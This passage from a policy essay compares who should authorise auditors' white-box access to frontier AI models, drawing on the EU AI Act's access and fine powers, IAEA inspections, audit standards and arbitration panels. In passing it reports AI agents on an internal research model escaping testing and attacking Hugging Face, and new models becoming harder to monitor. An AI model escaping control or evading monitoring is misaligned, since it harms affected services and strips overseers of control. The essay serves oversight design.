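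A party who wants a refusal may therefore not have to win the argument. It can appeal, ask for another security check or leave a seat on the panel empty until refusing has become the correct decision. An order on the first day to preserve the model and its logs would make that tactic much less effective. If the order cut the daily risk of loss to 1%, about 74% of the expected benefit would survive a 30-day wait, and the threshold would be about 13.5%. That is slightly better than the 14.3% or so for a decision in one week without such an order. A slow authoriser can thus be tolerable if someone can freeze the evidence quickly. But freezing evidence doesn't delay a release, so when access is meant to inform a release decision, a slow authorisation is still harmful unless the release waits too.

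The formula's largest omission is the developer's response. A developer that expects auditors to look inside its models may train them more carefully, a benefit the formula leaves out. It may also keep fewer records, or train a model until the usual probes find nothing, which would lower *p* without making the model safer. Auditors may respond too, since one who knows that the official's threshold is 40% has a reason to exaggerate.

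Assuming that everyone agrees on *p* is also optimistic. In practice, the authoriser has to estimate it from what the auditor and developer choose to reveal, and the developer knows far more than the authoriser or the auditor. *D* can also change. If supervised access on the developer's premises reduced it from 10 to 2, the correct threshold would fall to 2%, the same as that of the auditor who had ignored most of the cost. Finding a problem averts a loss only if somebody then fixes it or stops the release, and the authoriser may not have the power to order either.

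## The auditor decides alone

The most direct way to take the decision away from the developer is to give it to the auditor, who has already seen the evidence and doesn't need to persuade anyone else. The auditor may be a public authority, of which the European Commission is the clearest example, that can order a company to open its model and fine it for refusing. But it may also be a private firm that the company has hired. Such a firm can decide that it needs white-box access and what to write if it doesn't get it, but it can't compel anyone to provide that access.

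### How the Commission can order access

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A department of the Commission called the AI Office does the work. In its official guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

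Formal action usually begins with a request for documents or information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission must state what it wants and why, the legal basis, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The answers may describe a model's internals, but they don't allow anyone to examine the internals themselves.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, roughly the dangers that the most capable models pose to the EU as a whole, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The second ground does not mention Article 91, so the office could apparently start an evaluation without first sending a questionnaire and waiting for the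 answers.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, before it evaluates a model. The Board can advise against an evaluation but can't veto it. The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fine for refusing.

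Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that ordinary software uses to query a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left it unclear whether access included the weights. The European Commission mostly settled the question in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Under Article 2 of the regulation, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is interacting with the model, which is broad enough to cover reading and editing activations. The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more.

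Several details in Article 2 address problems METR ran into at OpenAI. The decision can set minimum speeds and processing capacity. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation, which would presumably cover safety filters.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This stops the developer from learning the tests and training the next model to pass them. However, the same logs would help the developer notice someone copying the weights. A sensible order might turn off logs of what the evaluators type but keep logs of outgoing data, which the wording seems to allow.

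The Commission decides whether there is a trigger, whether to authorise access, and its scope. The only legal limit on scope is that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, testing and authorisation are slightly separated, because an expert who wants to look deeper must first persuade the Commission.

### If the developer refuses or goes to court

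Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to give access. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

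A fine punishes refusal but doesn't secure access, and a rich enough developer might pay it and keep refusing. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the refusal lasted, but sets no rate for them. The Commission has stronger powers. As Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where there is non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The Commission could use this power to delay a release until the audit is done, although a refusal of access might not meet both conditions by itself.

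A developer that objects to the order itself can ask the EU's General Court to annul it. No judge has to approve the order beforehand, and suing doesn't suspend it unless the court decides otherwise (Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). Under the implementing regulation, a pending case pauses the five-year period in which the Commission may impose a fine, but the deadline for giving access keeps running.

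The developer would therefore need a judge to grant a temporary suspension. To get one, it would have to show a plausible case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour. In 2020 Facebook's Irish subsidiary asked for the suspension of a Commission order that required it to hand over many internal documents in a competition case. The President of the General Court suspended the order for documents containing sensitive personal data until a procedure was in place for a few Commission officials to examine them in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present. Facebook lost the main case in May 2023, nearly three years after bringing it.

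A developer ordered to hand over its weights would have a stronger argument about irreparable harm than Facebook did, since a judgment in its favour couldn't undo the theft of a copy. A judge might well respond as in Facebook's case, by replacing the order for a copy with supervised access on the developer's servers. The Commission could avoid this by asking for supervised access from the start.

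### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission had not announced an access decision under Article 92 by early December 2026. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That appears to rule out an access order against either company. The statement does not cover other developers, but no order against any of them has come to light.

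The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and only then does the company risk a fine.

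In October it emerged that the AI Office had also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the office found them insufficient. The first ground for an evaluation applies only when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Documents supplied voluntarily don't meet that condition, which may be why the office made formal requests instead of moving to an evaluation, though it could have tried the systemic-risk ground.

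The requests also started a dispute about what the Act covers. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An unnamed Commission official conceded that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

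This matters for white-box access because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model. If Scannell is right, the Commission could order OpenAI to give access to its commercial models but not to the internal model, which did most of the damage. The official's reading would let the Commission inspect such a model, but only after it has escaped. Neither reading is much help to an auditor who wants to examine a model during testing, when the findings could do the most good.

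In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Those reports are a good reason to look at activations rather than rely on letters alone. In the same month three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Bloomberg reported in December that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before opening proceedings.

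A staff shortage is one explanation for the slow start. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A white-box evaluation needs people who can run experiments on a model's internals, and the companies under investigation want to hire the same people. The Brussels research institute CEPS (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to test dangerous cyber capabilities in-house without relying on developers' own assurances.

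Concern about trade may also have held back the AI Office. In July the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, as reported in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The threat wasn't about access to AI models, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the AI Office. But the Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so if it ordered an American company to open its weights, it would have to deal with any tariffs that followed.

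Four months is also a short time for a new regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but it fined nobody in the first year of those early cases. The Commission may still use Article 92. The record so far shows only that a body with few staff and many other concerns has not been quick to use its power to order access.

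### Inspectors with a day's notice

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar power for much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its ordinary inspections concentrate on places where a state has declared nuclear material. In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from such inspections, the IAEA's member states agreed a Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its existing obligations. It allows inspectors to visit other places to check that the state's declaration is complete, which is called "complementary access". More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force.

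The agency's staff decide on these visits without a vote by its governing board. Article 4 of the protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The written notice must state the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors intend to do. If the visit is about an inconsistency in the state's declaration, the agency must first give the state a chance to explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

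The state can't refuse access to protect its secrets, but it can ask for "managed access". It might cover a control panel or keep inspectors away from a proprietary process, as long as they can still rule out undeclared nuclear work. Managed access is similar to supervised access to a model on the developer's own servers. The inspectors decide whether to enter, and the two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see.

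The agency has recently used the power only about a hundred times a year, compared with roughly two thousand ordinary inspections. The protocol forbids "mechanistic" or systematic checking of everything a state declares. A state where inspectors make several short-notice visits a year, and usually find nothing, has less reason to treat the next visit as an accusation or a crisis. The AI Office has no such routine, so its first access order will be a major event, however modest its scope.

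A state can refuse the agency's request, as Iran did after the agency asked in January 2020 for access to two places where it suspected past undeclared nuclear activity. The agency's board passed a resolution in June calling on Iran to cooperate, and the two sides reached an agreement in late August, seven months after the request. Access should have taken a day. Despite the delay, samples from both places contained particles of processed uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol.

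Delay hurt those inspectors less than it would hurt an AI auditor, because traces of uranium can survive years of cleaning, whereas a developer can delete a model's logs in an afternoon. A seven-month refusal would probably ruin an AI audit unless the developer had to preserve the evidence in the meantime. However, unlike the IAEA, the Commission can fine a developer and shut it out of a large market. A developer can escape the Act by leaving the EU, much as Iran abandoned the protocol, but it would lose its European customers.

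### When the developer hires the auditor

A private auditor has no such powers and can sanction a company only through what it writes. Financial auditors have developed ways of using this sanction over decades. International Standard on Auditing 705, which covers when to depart from a clean opinion, sets out what to do when management restricts the auditor's access. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the board or whoever else oversees management, and looks for another way to get the evidence.

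If a financial auditor still can't get the evidence, the next step depends on what errors it could be missing. If the possible errors are serious but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which in effect approves the rest. If they could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor should resign where the law allows and it is practicable. Otherwise it issues a disclaimer, stating that it can't give an opinion. The auditor gives an adverse opinion, that the accounts are wrong, when it has enough evidence and has found serious errors throughout.

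An accountant who can't get the necessary access issues a disclaimer, saying they can't give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the developer. This puts more pressure on the developer, but it may be unfair when the developer has a real security concern, and someone still has to judge whether the refusal was justified. A disclaimer doesn't require that judgment, so it would be the easier rule to adopt first.

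Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which invited METR back after an inconclusive draft report. METR doesn't claim that the draft caused the invitation, and OpenAI may have wanted a thorough report anyway. But a company that had asked for an investigation probably wouldn't want the published report to say that the investigators couldn't tell what happened.

Disclaiming an opinion works as a sanction only if somebody cares about the opinion. A listed company with a disclaimer on its accounts has trouble with its lenders and its stock exchange, but a developer whose auditor disclaims an opinion on deception may lose nothing unless its customers, insurers or regulators insist on a clean one. The auditor also has to be willing to write the disclaimer, and the best evidence on that comes from a study of factories in India.

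The state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited by private firms. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

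Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying, and audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. Plants with the reformed audits also cut their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at plants that had been polluting heavily.

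These auditors could already enter the plants and take samples, so access alone didn't produce honest reports. Giving a developer's chosen auditor the final say on white-box access could fail in the same way, because the auditor could decide every time that it was unnecessary. A second technician can catch a false pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, but nobody can measure whether a suspicion was strong enough to justify white-box access, so a wrong decision not to escalate would be even harder to catch.

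The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together, along with pay above the market rate. For AI audits, the central pool and random assignment look easy to copy in principle, but random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent firms, and very few can run white-box tests on a frontier model. Repeat checks on a sample of audits might be more practical. A second team could receive the first team's evidence and say whether it would have asked for more access.

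### Would the auditor search without good cause?

The main objection to giving a public auditor this much power is that it will open models without enough grounds for suspicion. In the illustration with *p*, *L* and *D*, the auditor acted on any chance above 2%, when the correct threshold was 10%. Suppose such an auditor opens 100 models, each with a 5% chance of hiding a serious problem. It will find about five problems and avert a loss of 500, but cause an expected loss of 1,000 through leaks and lost secrets. The auditor will still look diligent, because people will remember the five discoveries.

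The usual reply is that written reasons, a proportionality requirement and later court review will keep the auditor honest. An official who has to state the purpose of an evaluation, and explain why it covers this model and these components, can't easily justify a search made only in the hope of finding something. There is some evidence that courts enforce these limits. In 2011 European Commission inspectors searched the German railway company Deutsche Bahn over one suspicion, after being briefed on a second that wasn't in the written decision. They found documents about the second and used them to justify further searches. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled the further searches, but accepted that the Commission hadn't needed a judge's permission in advance.

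That judgment took four years, and it barred the Commission from relying on what it had found. This remedy works well for documents in a competition case, where the harm to the company is mostly the fine that follows. It would do little for a developer whose weights had leaked in the meantime. Later review mainly restrains auditors who expect it and care about losing.

Better terms of access are a more dependable answer. If supervised access on the developer's premises cuts *D* from 10 to 2, the same 100 inspections cause expected harm of 200 and avert 500, so even the over-eager auditor does more good than harm. The fishing objection is strongest against orders to hand over a copy of the weights, and much weaker against a few weeks of supervised work on two layers of activations.

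The objection also assumes an auditor keener to investigate than the Commission is. The Commission would face much of the blame if weights leaked during its evaluation, so it probably bears more of *D* than a typical auditor does. It also has 36 people to cover all the world's frontier developers, and so far it has only sent questions. The safeguards against fishing don't address an auditor's failure to investigate.

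### Judging the option

The rules allow a public auditor to act very quickly. The IAEA needs a day, and Article 92 sets no minimum time for consulting the Board or for giving access. In practice, consulting the Board could delay access. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk, so the AI Office will need a way to consult it between meetings. Developers can also ask for extensions, which the Commission may refuse if they would harm the investigation. More seriously, neither Article 92 nor Article 2 of the implementing regulation mentions an order to preserve the model and its logs in the meantime. A private auditor can start sooner, often within days, if the developer agrees.

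Resistance to capture depends mostly on who picks and pays the auditor. The Commission picks its own experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise, since a strict ban might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. But the independence rules cover only past ties, so they don't stop an expert from taking a job with the developer soon after the evaluation, the kind of reward that De Chiara and Schwarz describe. A private auditor that the developer chooses and pays is poorly protected against capture, as the evidence from Gujarat suggests.

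Member states have no veto, which makes it harder to block an evaluation for political reasons. If France wanted to protect Mistral, its representative on the Board could object but couldn't stop the evaluation. Pressure on the Commission itself can still work, because it has to weigh tariffs and many other concerns, and no voting rule will change that. Washington could also forbid an American company to give foreigners access to its model, as it did with Mythos, and the company would then have to disobey one government or the other. A private auditor is less vulnerable to tariffs but just as vulnerable to an export order.

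A public auditor is more accountable for the access orders it makes than for those it decides against. A developer that receives an order gets written reasons and can challenge the order in court. If the AI Office decides not to order access to a suspicious model, the developer won't complain, and hardly anyone else will know there was a decision to challenge. Members of the European Parliament can ask questions, but they need to know what to ask about. A yearly report to Parliament, in confidence if necessary, could list each case in which the AI Office's staff recommended white-box access and their superiors refused.

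## An independent arbiter or panel decides

An auditor who decides alone may be biased by wanting the evidence too much or by fearing blame for a leak. With an independent arbiter, the auditor would instead request deeper access, the developer would respond, and a person or standing panel with no part in the audit would rule on the request, ideally within days and without the formality of a court.

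An independent body may have the power to mediate, to make binding decisions, or only to advise. Suppose an auditor wants access to all of a model's activations for six weeks, and the developer offers only queries. A mediator might get them to settle on two layers for three weeks, but if the developer still refused, the auditor would get no access to activations. An arbiter would hear both sides and set terms that bind them. An advisory panel would send a recommendation to someone else, such as a regulator, who would make the final decision and could ignore the advice. Of the three, only the arbiter authorises access in the full sense.

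An arbiter's power can come from a contract. If the developer and auditor agree beforehand to accept the arbiter's ruling, courts in most countries will enforce it under the New York Convention of 1958. The developer still has to consent to this clause, but it is better to seek consent before anyone knows what the audit will find.

A statute can impose an arbiter instead. In Britain, either party to a building contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply straight away, even if it plans to challenge the decision in court. This works because a court can later order the winner to repay the money. Leaked weights can't be recovered that way, so an arbiter for AI audits could safely require immediate compliance only for supervised access.

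### What the AI proposals would set up

Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators for disputes over the scope or burden of an access request. They suggest arbitration for disputes that discussion doesn't resolve, including whether an auditor was right to count a refusal against the company and how much of a report the company may redact. One possible arbitrator they name is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies.

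The new body would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and track the market. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose a fine or refer a serious case for enforcement. These powers apply only to auditors, so none would let the body order a developer to grant white-box access. Its authority to arbitrate would have to come from a contract or a law that Brundage and colleagues don't describe.

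It could still put pressure on developers indirectly, by requiring every accredited auditor to insist on an arbitration clause. Developers then couldn't find an accredited auditor who would work without one, but this matters only if they need an accredited audit. Brundage and colleagues hope that governments and insurers will create that need, and they seem to see some of these organisations as possible arbitrators too. An insurer that covered both the harm a model does and the theft of its weights would have an unusually balanced stake in the decision, although it would also be selling policies to the developer.

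An earlier proposal, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), also takes the PCAOB as its model. Its oversight board would set the expected scope of audits and police auditors' independence. The board could prevent many access disputes, for example by ruling that every audit for deception includes access to activations. It would help less when an audit found something unexpected, which is when escalation matters most.

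*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes an audit review board for audits of AI-automated research inside a lab. The people whose work was audited, or their managers, could appeal against the findings. The board would rule on the appeal using notes or a recording of the audit, and could send in a separate team to repeat the audit. For white-box access, the auditor would need the same right of appeal, since the auditor is the one disadvantaged by a refusal.

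### Sixty experts and an alarm

The EU already has a standing scientific panel of independent experts, provided for by Article 68 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. One such condition is high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

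The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. Because the majority is of members rather than votes cast, an expert who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes against. The panel's rules of procedure can reduce this effect with a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

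Once the AI Office has a complete alert from the panel, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand changes from the developer, or close the alert without acting. It can ask the panel for more information at any time, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers, which can extend the two weeks. The panel can therefore prompt an evaluation but can't order one. If the AI Office does evaluate the model, it can use its own powers to demand white-box access.

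The panel can also ask for documents from a developer with the support of only a third of its members, or 20, but again the AI Office decides. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert, which is odd, because ignoring a warning about a dangerous model seems to need more explanation than refusing a request for documents. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) had asked for deadlines and for a public web page giving the reasons for the office's decisions on panel requests. The final regulation includes the deadlines but not the web page.

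Neither the Commission nor the panel had announced an alert by early December 2026. The panel may have issued one without announcing it, since the regulation doesn't clearly require publication. But the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of its 23 November meeting, describes a panel still getting started. The experts had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, and they spent the afternoon discussing the scope of their initial work.

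Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own investigative powers began in August 2026. But the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year, as applications closed in September 2025 and the appointments took until the following June. The panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of AI models on 9 October, nearly three months after the last attack on Hugging Face.

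### A developer that objects must offer something else

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what an arbiter for AI audits would do. It covers researchers who need internal data from very large online platforms to study the risks they create. A national regulator, rather than the platform, decides who gets the data. This regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. The coordinator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and needs the data for the stated purpose. It then sends the platform a binding "reasoned request" for the data.

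The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another means of access, or other data, that would still serve the researcher's purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to rule on the amendment, and there is a mediation procedure if the platform still disagrees.

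The duty to propose an alternative is worth copying. A developer that objected to letting an auditor see activations would have to suggest another method, perhaps running the auditor's probe on its own servers and returning only the scores. The arbiter could then ask whether the alternative would answer the auditor's question, which is easier than weighing a bare claim about trade secrets. This would add little burden for a developer with a real security concern, but one that didn't want the question answered would have to propose an alternative that fails and defend it to experts.

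The timetable is less attractive, because a coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide on an application. With the two 15-day periods, that comes to about 142 calendar days before the platform has handed over anything. In the earlier illustration, an order to preserve the evidence cut the daily risk of losing it to 1%. Even with that order, only 24% of the expected benefit would remain after 142 days, and the probability of a hidden problem would have to be about 42%, rather than 10%, to justify access. A decision about releasing a model can't wait that long, though social media research often can.

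The Digital Services Act dates from October 2022, but researchers could not apply for platforms' internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A year of practice is too little to show how coordinators treat objections from platforms. There is better evidence of what happens when no coordinator is involved. Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. This counts against letting the audited company decide, though it doesn't prove that a coordinator does better.

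### How the World Bank's panel stopped losing votes

The World Bank's Inspection Panel has a much longer record. The Bank set it up in 1993, after protests over its support for a dam on India's Narmada river. People can complain to the panel's three members if they think a Bank project has harmed them because the Bank broke its own rules. The panel recommends whether to investigate, and the Bank's Board, whose directors represent the member governments, decides whether to authorise an investigation.

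Formally, an investigation concerns the Bank's conduct, not the borrowing country's. Borrowing governments, which had seats on the Board, didn't see it that way. When the panel recommended investigating a project in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, the Board declined and asked for a progress review instead. In 1997 the panel recommended an investigation of the resettlement of families displaced by Brazil's Itaparica dam. Brazil produced a plan to fix the problems shortly before the Board met, and the Board voted the investigation down. The same year, after complaints about a power project at Singrauli in India, the Board allowed only a desk study from Washington.

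The action plans made an investigation look unnecessary. When an auditor asks to look inside a model, a developer could do the same by promising to retrain it. The retrained model might well behave better in tests, but nobody would find out what was wrong with the old one, or whether retraining had removed the problem or only hidden it.

In April 1999 the Board clarified the panel's rules. The Board would authorise the investigations that the panel recommended without judging the merits of the complaint, and directors could discuss only whether the complaint met technical conditions, such as whether the complainants had already gone to the Bank's management. Management also had to stop using action plans agreed with the borrower to answer charges that the Bank had broken its rules. The Board has since routinely approved the panel's recommendations.

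The clarification narrowed what the borrowing countries' directors could argue about, and that was apparently enough, even though those countries kept all their votes. Their governments also kept some control, since the panel still needs a country's consent to inspect a project on its territory. The AI Office could make a similar commitment without any change to the AI Act, by announcing that it will evaluate a model after every valid alert unless it publishes a reason not to.

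A later reform shows how mediation can delay an investigation. Since 2020, once the Board has approved an investigation, the complainants and the borrower can choose to try dispute resolution first. The investigation then waits for up to a year, or 18 months if they extend the process. This may suit a family that wants new land more than a report. An auditor mostly wants the evidence, so the arbiter's deadline should keep running during any mediation over access to a model.

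### Do experts judge the need for access better?

The best argument for a panel of specialists is that the need for access is largely a technical matter, and intuition about it is misleading. Goyal and colleagues describe access, queries and computing power as partly "fungible", meaning that an auditor can sometimes make up for less of one with more of another. They draw curves joining the combinations that give equally good results. If the developer refuses access to a model's internals, an arbiter who knows the shape of the curve can ask whether ten times as many queries would do instead. The extra queries would often be enough in a fairness audit, but not in an audit where the developer fakes its answers.

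A generalist judge would probably struggle to tell these cases apart, and even an expert couldn't simply look up the answer. Goyal and colleagues needed every level of access and the correct result for each test to draw the curves, and an arbiter in a live dispute has neither. The curves also give only a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve, because someone may find a better method for the same access. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones, so competent specialists could disagree about whether a given request was worth granting.

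The decision also depends on more than need. A researcher who studies activations can estimate the chance of finding something, and a security engineer can estimate the chance of a leak, but neither has special authority on how much risk of theft the public should accept for a better chance of catching a dangerous model. A legislature could settle that by writing a threshold into the panel's mandate, leaving the experts to judge whether a case meets it. Without a threshold, the panel will have to make a political judgment it was not asked to make as part of its technical ruling.

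### The same few people

People who understand frontier models well enough to rule on access have usually worked for the developers, audited them or campaigned about them. The European Commission's published list of 60 panel members suggests how small the field is. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 are current or former members of a single research centre. Seven of the 60, including Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for deep access. At the time of that paper, Charlotte Stix was at Apollo Research and Michael Chen at METR, two organisations that ask developers for access. None of this shows that anyone's judgment can be bought, but a developer facing such a panel might reasonably worry that it favours auditors, while campaigners worry that it favours developers.

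The EU's rule on conflicts is fairly loose. During their term, experts can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family. The draft was stricter and barred "financial or other interests" in a provider. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes on this point in the final version. An expert who owns shares in a developer now has to declare them but isn't automatically disqualified. The rule also sets no cooling-off period, so an expert can join a developer the day after leaving the panel.

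The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a stricter rule on conflicts of interest. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that AI companies have spent so much on universities and think tanks that conflicts can't be managed and must be eliminated. It also warned that developers would challenge decisions in court if the panel wasn't impartial, and cited a 2024 judgment in which a drug company had won on that ground. A strict rule therefore protects the panel's decisions against challenges from developers as well as campaigners.

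Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, takes the other side in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner accepts that the best people often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and thinks this is tolerable if enough members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. That is reasonable for a panel that needs 31 votes to act, but it is a poor rule for an arbiter who sits alone or with two colleagues, because one member with a conflict of interest can then decide the case.

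Cooling-off periods are a partial remedy. Members of the World Bank's panel serve a single five-year term, can't have worked for the Bank in the previous two years, and can never work for it again. A lifetime ban on working for any frontier developer would prevent developers from rewarding panel members with later jobs, but few researchers in their twenties and thirties, the people Zenner most wants on the panel, would accept it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. By the same logic, a recent employee could explain a model's architecture to the arbiter but not vote.

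Choosing panel members at random from a roster makes it harder to stack a panel. Suppose that 15 people on a roster of 60 would always side with developers. Someone who wanted to help a developer could appoint three of them to a three-person panel every time. If the panel were drawn by lottery, those 15 would have a majority on only about 15% of panels. But a lottery can't correct a bias that most of the roster shares. If 40 of the 60 lean the same way, they will have a majority on about 74% of panels.

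Random selection can also leave a panel without the expertise that justified having one. If only ten people on the roster know how to work with activations, a random panel of three will include none of them 57% of the time. Reserving one seat for a specialist and drawing the others from everyone else would guarantee that expertise. However, the other members would then tend to defer to the specialist, so that person's conflicts of interest would matter more.

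### Whoever appoints the panel

A body that picks an arbiter's members, renews their terms and assigns their cases has a good deal of influence over the rulings. The Commission does all three for the EU panel. It also appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, which must agree to the rules of procedure. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has made Alessandro Abate its Lead Scientific Adviser, and the Commission's list in November still had him on the panel. The conflict rule covers ties to AI companies, not to the office that the panel is supposed to alert, so it doesn't apply here. However, the panel can issue alerts on its own initiative, and the experts may not take instructions from anyone.

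Governments also have a say in who sits on the panel. Zenner reports that the member states, which had to approve the panel's rules, pressed for national quotas. Each EU country gets at least one expert if it has a qualified applicant, none can have more than three, and four-fifths of the seats go to Europeans. Zenner doubted that very small states could all supply someone ready for the work. The experts serve in a personal capacity, but a government that wants a say in renewals would naturally focus on the expert from its own country.

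An arbiter may lose its independence if one government can dismiss its members. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and can remove them. It removed the board's chairman in 2021, after a change of administration, and a later chair resigned in 2025 when the next administration's head of the SEC asked her to. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to be able to appoint and remove members of their proposed body, so that no single government controls it. That would help if each government filled its own seats, but requiring them to agree on every member would give each a veto and could leave seats empty.

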